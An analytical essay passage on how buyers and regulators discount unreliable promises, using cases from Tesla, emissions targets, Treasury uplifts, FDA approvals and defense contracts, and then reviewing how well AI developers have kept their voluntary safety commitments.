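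Buyers and investors do not believe every announcement. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats early product announcements as cheap talk and shows that a company's concern for its reputation can make them partly informative. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) compared announcements with share prices and found that investors valued those that came with evidence and were hard to reverse, and ignored bluffs. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found in 1997 that 101 firms lost an average of 5.25% of their market value when they announced they had missed a date for a new product.

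That discipline depends on someone wanting the product. A customer who has planned around new software will notice when it doesn't arrive, and may buy elsewhere. If an AI developer finishes its internal monitoring system six months late, its customers can use the same models as before and may never hear of the delay. Software companies therefore had a stronger reason to meet their dates than AI developers have to meet many of their safety goals, yet nearly half of those products were still late.

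### Choosing the most optimistic estimate

A buyer can end up with a late supplier even if every supplier is honest and unbiased. Suppose three suppliers would each take exactly 12 months to build a monitoring system. None of them knows this, so each makes an estimate. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of two months, so about two thirds fall between 10 and 14 months. The buyer hires whoever gives the shortest estimate, which will probably be less than 12 months.

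The shortest of the three estimates will average about 10.3 months, so the buyer should expect the work to finish 1.7 months late. The work will be late in seven cases out of eight, because it finishes on time only if all three suppliers overestimate. With ten suppliers, the shortest estimate would average 8.9 months and the expected delay would be 3.1 months, because more competition shortens the winning estimate without speeding up the work.

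James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. With three equally good options, the buyer's expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, which gives the 1.7 months in the example. The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the buyer is then more likely to choose the best supplier rather than the one with the most over-optimistic estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader spotted an error, and found that the curse weakens more slowly than they had first claimed.

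| True times of the three suppliers | Chance of choosing the fastest | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 and 12 months | no supplier is faster | 1.7 months |
| 10, 12 and 14 months | 73% | 1.1 months |
| 8, 12 and 16 months | 92% | 0.4 months |

Overseers of AI developers seldom invite bids for safety work, but people still choose among estimates. Managers at a developer may hear dates from several teams and put the most attractive projects on the public schedule. A hospital may pick the AI supplier that promises a safeguard soonest. A legislator who opposes a new law may point to the developer with the most ambitious goals as proof that the industry will act on its own. Each of them should expect the promise they picked to slip more than the average promise on offer.

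The example assumes the suppliers' errors are independent. AI developers hire from the same small group of people and face many of the same technical problems, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Choosing the earliest date then adds less to the delay, but comparing developers also gives less protection against an error they all share.

### Tesla's self-driving dates

Tesla first gave dates for self-driving cars when nobody knew how to build them, which is an important similarity to AI safety research. In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. In April 2019 he told investors there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

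In October 2020, Tesla began releasing test software for city streets to a selected group of customers, who had to supervise it. In 2024 the company added the word "Supervised" to the product's name. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, about five years after Musk's date. The service started with a small number of cars and a Tesla employee in the passenger seat. Earlier that year, Musk had acknowledged that some owners who had paid for full self-driving would need a new computer in their cars.

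Tesla delivered late, the first version was far smaller than the one Musk had described, and the claim about existing hardware turned out to be wrong. The reasons are less clear. Customers paid thousands of dollars in advance for the software, so Tesla profited from their belief that it was nearly ready. Musk also had years of missed dates to learn from. But the students in Buehler's experiments knew they were usually late and stayed optimistic anyway, so a long run of missed dates doesn't prove that the speaker was lying.

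Courts and regulators have treated the dates and the claims about the cars differently. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over what Tesla and Musk had said about self-driving. The judge regarded many of the statements as plans for the future, which American securities law protects under certain conditions, and found that the shareholders had not made an adequate case for fraud over the others. Customers got further in August 2025, when another federal judge in California let a group of buyers sue together over claims including the one about hardware. That December, the state's motor vehicle regulator adopted a finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names of its driving software.

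An overseer can look for the same difference in a safety schedule. "We will monitor all critical work by January" is a forecast, and the developer can later blame events if it fails, whereas "Our records already cover 60% of critical work" is either true or false on the day the developer publishes it. An AI developer's failure would be harder to notice than Tesla's, because anyone who bought Tesla's software could see that the car still needed a driver, but few people outside an AI developer could see whether its monitoring worked.

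### Emissions targets for 2020

Companies' climate targets are a closer match in that respect. They are mostly voluntary, the company reports its own progress, and no customer is waiting for delivery. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms that had set emissions targets for 2020. The targets came from CDP, an organisation that surveys companies every year for environmental data. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

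By their own reports, 633 firms (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) failed. The remaining 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them before the final results were due and never disclosed an outcome. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of those firms stopped in 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports, for example, that Finnair's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention its old target, and that the company had set two new ones for 2025 and 2045.

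An outsider's estimate of how reliable these firms are depends heavily on how she counts the ones that didn't report a result. The success rate is 88% if she leaves them out and 61% if she counts them all as failures. The true rate is probably in between, since some firms had replaced their old target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and her colleagues could use other data to work out the results for non-reporting firms whose target was a fixed cut in total emissions, and 63% of those would have missed. If the same was true of all the non-reporting firms, about 72% of the whole group reached their targets.

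That is a much better record than Flyvbjerg's projects have, but the two are hard to compare. Each firm sets its own target, and the average was a reduction of about 24%. Richard Heede, a climate researcher quoted by Columbia News Service, called such commitments "often modest". Jiang and her colleagues found, however, that the firms that failed had not set more demanding targets than the rest. They also classed a firm as successful if it met one target and openly failed none, even if it had quietly dropped another. An AI developer that writes its own goals can likewise score well by choosing easy ones, so an overseer needs to know how hard a goal was before giving credit for meeting it.

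The failures drew little attention. Jiang and her colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the 88. Share prices, environmental ratings and the tone of press coverage did not change significantly. But when firms first announced their targets, their ratings and press coverage had improved. They could gain most of the reputational benefit at the start and lose little by missing the target years later.

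In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of the firms let their targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and her colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, though these countries also differ in other ways. Firms with more media coverage on greenhouse gases were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to let them disappear.

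AI developers get far more press attention than most of these firms, which should make it harder for them to drop a goal quietly. But emissions have an agreed unit, and CDP asks every company the same questions each year, so Jiang and her colleagues could use the answers to find targets that had disappeared. AI safety goals have no common unit, so a developer can more easily replace a goal with one that sounds similar.

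The three firms that got press coverage for missing their targets, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the failure in their own reports. Journalists seem to have learned of the failures from the companies themselves, so firms that said nothing escaped attention. Around the time of the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8% and shares in FedEx by 4.2%, after allowing for movements in the wider market, but two companies are too few to show that the articles caused the falls. Many companies still set these targets. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of the targets are at risk.

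## How have buyers and regulators learned to discount promises?

Governments and drug regulators have to keep dealing with suppliers even after railways and drug trials have run late, because the public still needs railways and patients still want new drugs. Several buyers and regulators have therefore written rules for relying less on promises, or for holding something back until the supplier delivers. Some of these rules have been in force for decades, long enough for overseers of AI developers to learn from how suppliers responded.

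### Britain's optimism-bias uplifts

British officials seeking money for a public project have to estimate its cost and duration. In October 2001 a Treasury minister told Parliament that a study was looking at overruns in major public procurement over 20 years, in sectors including defence, health, IT and transport (Hansard, 2001). The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002) carried out the study, which covered 50 large projects. On average, the conventionally procured ones cost 47% more and took 17% longer than estimated.

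HM Treasury turned these findings into percentages, called optimism-bias uplifts, that officials add to their estimates when they lack better data. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives a lower and an upper figure for each type of project.

| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
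| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |

The last row includes software and leading-edge technology, so it is the closest to AI safety work. At the upper figure, an official who estimates that a new computer system will cost £10 million has to budget £30 million.

Officials start from the upper figure and reduce it by showing that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns, each of which accounts for a share of the uplift. Suppose an unusual tunnel is estimated to cost £100 million, and a 66% uplift brings the starting figure to £166 million. If unclear requirements account for 30% of the uplift and disputes with contractors for 20%, an official who has fully settled the requirements and solved half of the contract problems can remove 40% of it (30% plus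 half of 20%). The uplift falls to about 40%, and the planning figure to £140 million. The Treasury wants tangible evidence for each reduction, so a plan to settle the requirements next year does not justify one. It expects a well-managed project to reach the lower figure by the time the contract is awarded.

With fifty projects divided among several types, each percentage is based on only a few projects. For transport, *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) used larger samples and a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects completed projects of the same kind, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and lists the overruns from smallest to largest. The planner then decides how much risk of going over budget is acceptable and uses the list to find the matching uplift, which is the percentage to add to the estimate.

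| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of exceeding the budget | Uplift for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

Cost estimates for bridges and tunnels need a much smaller uplift than those for rail if the planner accepts an even chance of an overrun, but almost the same uplift if the planner wants to be fairly sure of staying within budget. So the right discount depends on both the supplier's record and how bad a shortfall would be for the person relying on the promise.

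Flyvbjerg described an early use of the method in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The promoters of an Edinburgh tram line had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. The record of past rail projects implied that they needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh opened a tram line in 2014 for about £776 million. The city had changed the route and scope by then, so this isn't a clean test, but raising the estimate was the right direction and the increase was probably too small.

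The Treasury's uplifts gave ministers more realistic figures when they made decisions. They don't seem to have ended the optimism, since the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, later said the problem "persists" despite the Treasury's guidance. Planners may not learn from past overruns. In the 70 years of transport data that Flyvbjerg used, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and the forecasts did not become more accurate.

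Promoters can also offset a known discount by lowering their estimates. If a promoter thinks ministers will approve £100 million and knows that they will add 40%, he can submit an estimate of £71 million. Reviewers can detect this only by comparing final costs with original estimates, and can then raise the uplift to correct for it. British officials have done some of this. A study for the Department for Transport collected forecasts from different stages of recent rail projects, along with their actual costs, to update the percentages.

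### Drugs approved before the final trial

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed companies to sell some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, without proof that patients live longer or feel better. In return for this "accelerated approval", the company promises to run a confirmatory trial, which tests for those benefits.

Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry its confirmatory trial, because it is already earning money and a failed trial could end that. Patients also become harder to recruit, since those who can get the drug from a doctor have little reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo. Some companies had no final trial plan, or had enrolled no patients, more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial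 Is "Underway"*. In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had passed their original completion date.

Congress changed the law that December. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* quotes the new law, under which the agency "may require, as appropriate" that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and can withdraw a drug if its maker does not pursue the trial diligently, according to FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025). The FDA had already made some companies start their trials before approval, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated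 approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*, but the law gave it explicit authority to do so.

The rule depends on what counts as "under way", since a company could enrol one patient and claim to have started. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA proposed that a trial should have a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date believable, and at least some patients enrolled. It would look at how many patients had joined, how fast they were joining and how many hospitals were taking part. But the draft set no minimum share of patients to be enrolled, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. It also left room for exceptions, such as drugs for some rare diseases, where starting a trial early is especially difficult, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval*.

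Starting a confirmatory trial does not guarantee timely results. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011, when its confirmatory trial had already begun enrolling. The trial recruited slowly and did not produce results until 2019. They showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023.

It is too early to tell whether the 2022 law has shortened the wait, because these trials take years. Withdrawals of unproven drugs have increased, but the increase began before the law. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites an analysis in *The Lancet Oncology* which found that 74% of withdrawals of cancer uses up to April 2023 came in the previous three years. Nearly all of that period was before the law could have had any effect.

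The law addresses the regulator's loss of leverage once a drug is approved. Before approval, a company has a strong incentive to recruit trial patients quickly because it wants to sell its drug. An AI regulator with the power to block a release would have the same leverage, and would lose much of it by accepting a promise to add a safeguard three months after launch.

### Suppliers who stopped believing a customer

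Customers over-promise too. Chipmakers need machines that take many months to build, so they send equipment suppliers forecasts of their purchases two or more years in advance. These "soft orders" aren't binding. A chipmaker usually places a firm order only three to six months before it wants delivery. The supplier needs more time than that, so it has to start work based on the forecast to deliver on time.

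*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 orders between one of the largest chipmakers and its 78 suppliers from September 1999 to July 2001. The machines cost about $1.4 million on average. Soft orders were free to cancel and an idle factory can lose over $100,000 an hour, so the chipmaker had a reason to order more than it needed. Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm.

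The suppliers responded by waiting. For each month the chipmaker moved an order's delivery date, the order took about a quarter of a month longer to arrive. Suppliers also delivered later after the chipmaker had cancelled other orders with them, much more so when the industry was busy and they had other customers to serve. The size of the cancellation effect is unclear. In one sentence, Terwiesch and colleagues give 1.59 days of delay for each extra percentage point of cancellations, and in others they give between 7.6 and 91.2 days.

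A supplier can be right to wait even if it thinks an order will probably go ahead. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from one supplier's behaviour that it considered a cancellation about twice as costly as a delay. In a simplified version of its choice, starting early costs 2 if the customer cancels, and waiting costs 1 if the customer buys. If the probability of a purchase is p, starting early is better only when 2 × (1 − p) is less than p, so p must exceed two thirds. The average soft order had a 53% chance of leading to a purchase, which was below that threshold. The supplier also considered storing finished equipment about three times as costly as a delay, which gave it another reason to wait.

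This rule protected the suppliers but made the relationship worse. The chipmaker cancelled more orders with suppliers that had delivered late, which gave those suppliers more reason to ignore its forecasts. Terwiesch and colleagues call this pattern tit for tat, where each side cooperates until the other stops. Neither side could be sure that the other was at fault. Demand for chips collapsed during the study period, so many cancellations may have been honest changes of plan. But a supplier couldn't tell those from orders the chipmaker had never meant to place.

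The chipmaker eventually redesigned its forecasts and began giving ranges. A range such as "between 5 and 10 tools this year" gives the supplier less certainty, but the customer doesn't have to break its word when plans change. An AI developer could similarly give two dates for a safety commitment, one it has an even chance of meeting and another it is 90% sure of meeting. *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) found that honest forecasting is more likely to last when the parties value a long relationship and exaggeration is fairly easy to detect. AI developers and their regulators will deal with each other for years, but exaggeration in a developer's safety schedule is usually hard to detect.

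### Paying contractors for results

The US Department of Defense often pays contractors an award fee, a bonus that depends on officials' judgement of their performance. It is meant for contracts where nobody can write objective targets for cost, schedule or technical quality. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined whether the bonuses encouraged better work.

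The department had paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees on the contracts in the study, whether or not the results met expectations. Development of the F/A-22 fighter ran more than two years late and cost almost 50% more than planned, but its contractor still received about 91% of the available fee.

GAO traced this to how the department ran the scheme. Officials often judged contractors on criteria that had little to do with whether the weapon arrived on time, on budget and in working order. They paid much of the bonus money for work they had rated only "acceptable" or "average". Contractors who missed a bonus often got a second chance to earn it. The department believed the bonuses improved performance but had collected no data to test this.

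Here the buyer graded the contractor, and the grades were still too generous. The officials who gave them had to work with the contractor the next day, and a poor grade could reflect badly on their own programme. So taking the judgement away from the supplier isn't enough if the new judge also prefers good news. Clear criteria matter too, because a contractor can hold excellent meetings and write prompt reports while the aircraft falls further behind schedule.

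After the report, the government issued guidance that linked fees more closely to results and discouraged second chances. Later procurement rules banned agencies from carrying unearned fees forward. Congress also cut one year's budget for the Joint Strike Fighter by almost $65 million because the programme had carried unpaid fees into later periods, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. In 2009 GAO estimated that limiting second chances on eight programmes would save about $450 million by late 2010. The government stopped paying for some failures, but these figures don't show whether contractors delivered better weapons, and GAO found that most agencies still could not measure whether the fees improved results.

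Federal agencies also record how well contractors perform. Officials rate a contractor's quality, timeliness and cost control, the contractor can reply, and other agencies consult the record when it bids again. This gives a company a reason to finish the current job well even after the bonus is gone. But in 2009 GAO found that agencies had not filed an assessment for most of the contracts that required one, and that procurement officials doubted the reliability of the ones they had. A bad rating is also less of a threat when only two or three companies can build what the buyer needs, and a customer who wants the most capable AI model has similarly few companies to choose from.

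### Grading climate pledges

Government promises to cut greenhouse-gas emissions to net zero, usually by about 2050, depend on decisions that later governments will make. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues worked out how much difference it makes to believe these promises. They graded each target by whether it was legally binding, whether the country had a credible plan for meeting it, and whether existing policies would bring emissions down over the next decade.

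The study covered 35 net-zero targets, of which only 12 were legally binding, according to CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap in net-zero climate targets*. About 90% of the targets received a confidence grade of "lower" or "much lower". Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) reports that China and the United States, the two largest emitters, were in the "lower" group. The European Union met all three conditions and was graded "higher".

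Rogelj and colleagues then estimated global warming several times, each time trusting more of the promises.

| What the estimate assumes | Median warming this century |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
| Current policies and higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| The same, with lower-confidence targets added | 2.0°C |
| The same, with much-lower-confidence targets added | 1.9°C |
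| All net-zero targets and all shorter-term pledges for about 2030 | 1.7°C |

Someone who trusts only governments' well-supported climate targets would plan for 2.4°C of warming, rather than the 1.7°C expected if every target is met. The lower-confidence targets account for 0.4°C of that difference, the largest share, and the least credible ones for only 0.1°C. A person with limited time would therefore learn more by checking China's and America's plans than by checking the least credible pledges. Even after discounting all but the higher-confidence targets, there is still a one-in-ten chance of 3.2°C, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

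The grades depend on judgement, and the study treats each group of targets as either fully met or ignored. Its estimate for current policies ranges from 1.7°C to 3.0°C, depending on what governments do after 2030. That range is larger than the effect of any of the discounts.

Most of the targets aren't due for decades, so nobody yet knows whether the grades predict success. One early case is consistent with them. The United States had no net-zero law in 2023, and in January 2025 a new president ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement. Rogelj and colleagues had described legally binding targets as insurance against this sort of political change. But a law isn't sufficient, and Insurance Journal listed Australia among the laggards even though it had written its target into law.

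Rogelj and colleagues did not conclude that weak targets are worthless. A country has to set an ambitious target before it has carried out the policies to meet it, and a target it is certain to meet adds no ambition. The same is true of an AI developer's research goals, so an overseer can welcome a difficult goal and still think the developer will probably miss it.

### When trusting an unverifiable forecast pays

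All of these rules assume that a listener does better by being suspicious. In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011), Özer, Zheng and Chen had volunteers play a manufacturer and a supplier in a situation where complete suspicion is best in theory. The volunteers trusted each other to some extent and were partly right to.

Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 44 participants at Michigan and 46 at Cornell. In each round, the manufacturer sees a private demand forecast of between 100 and 400 units and sends the supplier a report that nobody checks. The supplier then decides how much capacity to build. Actual demand can be up to 75 units above or below the forecast. The supplier pays 60 experimental dollars for each unit of capacity and receives 75 for each unit it sells. The manufacturer buys only what it needs and resells each unit for 100.

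The manufacturer would always like more capacity and loses nothing if the supplier builds too much, so the supplier should ignore the manufacturer's report. Reputation also can't explain honesty in the game, because the computer matched players anonymously with a new partner every round.

The players behaved differently. Manufacturers exaggerated, but those with higher forecasts still reported higher numbers, and suppliers built more when the reports were higher. Özer and his colleagues had found this under four combinations of cost and uncertainty. Leider and colleagues repeated the combination where the effect had been weakest and found it again at both universities.

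Their results also let us work out who gained. Each unsold unit costs the supplier 60 and each missing unit costs it 15 in lost profit, so a supplier that knew the forecast would build 45 units below it. The table compares that with the average behaviour at Cornell.

| Manufacturer's true forecast | Average report | Capacity the supplier built | Best capacity if it knew the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
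| 150 | 216 | 178 | 105 |
| 250 | 287 | 222 | 205 |
| 350 | 359 | 265 | 305 |

A supplier that ignored every report would do best to build about 159 units, and would earn roughly 1,720 a round. If both sides behaved exactly like the Cornell averages, the supplier would earn about 2,210. A supplier that knew the true forecast would earn 2,850. Real players varied around the averages, which would lower the 2,210 somewhat, but partial trust still looks considerably better than none.

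The trusting supplier earned more on average, but only because the good rounds made up for the bad ones. When the true forecast was 350, it earned about 3,980 and the suspicious supplier 2,390. When the true forecast was 150, it earned about 20 and the suspicious supplier 620. A business that buys hundreds of components can accept that trade-off, but an overseer worried about one catastrophic safeguard failure can't, because later successes would not make up for it.

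The stakes were also small, around $40 a session, and students may dislike lying to a stranger more than a company's lawyers and communications staff dislike choosing a favourable description. The chipmaker's suppliers were less trusting than the students, but they had seen the chipmaker cancel nearly half of its soft orders. It may be sensible to give an unfamiliar supplier some trust at first and withdraw it if the supplier's record is poor.

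### Three rules that recur

Discounting promises by past record is the only rule an outsider can apply without help from the party making the promise. The Treasury and the equipment suppliers both did this, but only the Treasury published its percentages and told promoters how to reduce them. A careful promoter therefore had a reason to reduce the risks, while a careful chipmaker would have had to guess how its suppliers were judging it. The rule works badly for AI developers that have made few dated promises, and it would discount a newcomer's promises as much as those of companies with worse intentions.

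A buyer or regulator needs something to withhold until a promise is kept. The Pentagon could withhold bonuses, and the FDA can withhold permission to sell. A hospital that buys an AI model could make part of the price depend on a promised safeguard, provided that the contract specifies what the safeguard must do and who will test it. Without those terms, the hospital would probably repeat the Pentagon's mistake of paying for satisfactory effort.

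Requiring work to have begun guards against promises that nobody is yet trying to keep. The FDA's rule on trials, Rogelj's question about existing policies, and the Treasury's refusal to reduce an uplift for risks that officials only plan to manage all reflect this requirement. Makena shows that work already begun can still take most of a decade, so the overseer also needs to know how fast it is progressing. She could ask Anthropic what share of its critical AI development work its central records cover today, and ask again a month later. If the answers were 40% and 45%, she would have good reason to doubt that the system would be complete by 1 January, although she would be taking the company's word for both figures.

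## Have AI developers kept their earlier safety promises?

Overseers who use a developer's past record to decide how much to discount its promises have only a few years of evidence. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

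### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

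The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure is more plausible because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none of the other five satisfied all three questions, so the average cannot be above 21%.

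A zero means that the search found no public proof, and a company can keep a promise without publishing any. Only one of the eight commitments, on reporting what models can do and how the company tested them, required companies to publish such information. A lack of public proof is also stronger evidence for some promises than for others. Suppose an overseer thinks it 70% likely that a company has a programme to catch insider threats, and that a company with one would mention it publicly half the time. If she finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 54%. Now suppose she also thinks it 70% likely that the company pays outsiders to report faults. Such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so perhaps 95% of companies with one would advertise it. If she finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 10%. Half the companies in the study scored zero on that commitment, and those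 zeros deserve more weight than the ones on security.

Some of the points companies earned mean little. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that generate either, and most of that half got full marks anyway. All sixteen had reported what their models could do, which companies have commercial reasons to do even without a promise. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

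Vague wording made some promises easy to keep. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, told Transformer (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*) that a scheme to reward people for reporting faults arguably complied even if it excluded many kinds of fault. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The companies had also promised to test models before release. OpenAI did test GPT-4o in 2024, but in a single week. An insider told *The Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners.

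The 53% measures how much the companies had documented by the end of 2024, so using it as the probability that a company keeps its promises would be a mistake.

### The Seoul deadline

The promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. They were to publish their frontier safety frameworks by a summit in Paris the following February. Nine days after the 10 February deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

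"Every part" is a strict test, and Meta was among the ten although it had published a framework a week before the deadline. Counting documents alone gives a more favorable result, since METR found that twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had published a framework by December 2025. But some of the companies that kept the promise had little left to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when they signed, so their success is weak evidence of whether a developer will meet a deadline for something it hasn't yet built.

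A published framework also has to be implemented. In the Future of Life Institute's survey for its Summer 2026 index, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had implemented most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks. The index lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still implementing theirs, more than a year after the deadline.

### The July 2026 review

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a "third-party review" had found leading companies backing away from some safety protocols. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same finding that day. Both articles describe the Future of Life Institute's index, so together they give overseers evidence from only one study.

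For that index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came top with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend heavily on judgement, because reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and it had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because those companies' customers decide which safety controls to add. That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

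The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. This finding is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

### What became of individual promises

The table sorts some of the best-known promises by outcome, as of autumn 2026.

| Outcome | Promise |
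|---|---|
| Kept | Anthropic: publish the standing instructions given to its Claude apps |
| Kept, after a late change to the terms | Anthropic: apply stricter safeguards to models that might help make biological weapons |
| Late | xAI: publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
| Late, though Google disagrees | Google: publish a safety report for each significant new model |
| Still overdue | Mistral and Z.ai: publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
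| Narrowed | OpenAI: spend 20% of its computing power on controlling superintelligent AI |
| Withdrawn openly | Anthropic: pause if its safeguards fall behind its models |
| Withdrawn silently | OpenAI: ban military use of its models |
| Unknown | xAI: keep its published instructions for Grok up to date |
| Unknown | Members of the Frontier Model Forum: share information about threats |

Anthropic has published the instructions it gives Claude in its web and mobile apps since August 2024, and the Future of Life Institute found them for thirteen models, with a record of updates. The published instructions leave out descriptions of the tools the model can use, and they don't cover use by businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. This promise took little effort to keep, and outsiders can check the result.

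The promise about stricter safeguards required more of Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with additional protections because it could not rule out that the model would give real help to someone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had changed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and it recorded the change in its public list of revisions. An overseer who checked the launch against only the new wording, and not the earlier version, would count the promise as kept in full and miss that Anthropic had made it easier to keep.

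The two promises with unknown outcomes are ones whose results outsiders can only partly see. xAI published Grok's instructions in 2025, after unauthorised changes to them caused two public embarrassments, and promised to update them regularly. When the institute looked in mid-2026, the latest update was from December. xAI may have stopped publishing, or it may have had nothing to change. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not disclose which companies shared what.

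### Late documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model 22 days later, on 16 April. A fuller one followed at the end of the month. Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish a report, including safety test results, for every significant public release. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them.

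The White House text set no deadline for the reports, so Google's defence may be correct on the wording. But anyone could already use the model, even though Google called the release "experimental". Customers who wanted to read the safety results before deciding whether to use it had to wait three weeks.

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft. It covered only future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May 2025 without an announcement, and the company released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July. The final framework appeared on 20 August, 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after xAI's own.

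The finished document was also weaker than the one xAI had promised. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to explain what they would do if a model crossed a danger threshold. The institute's reviewers found nothing in xAI's framework that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

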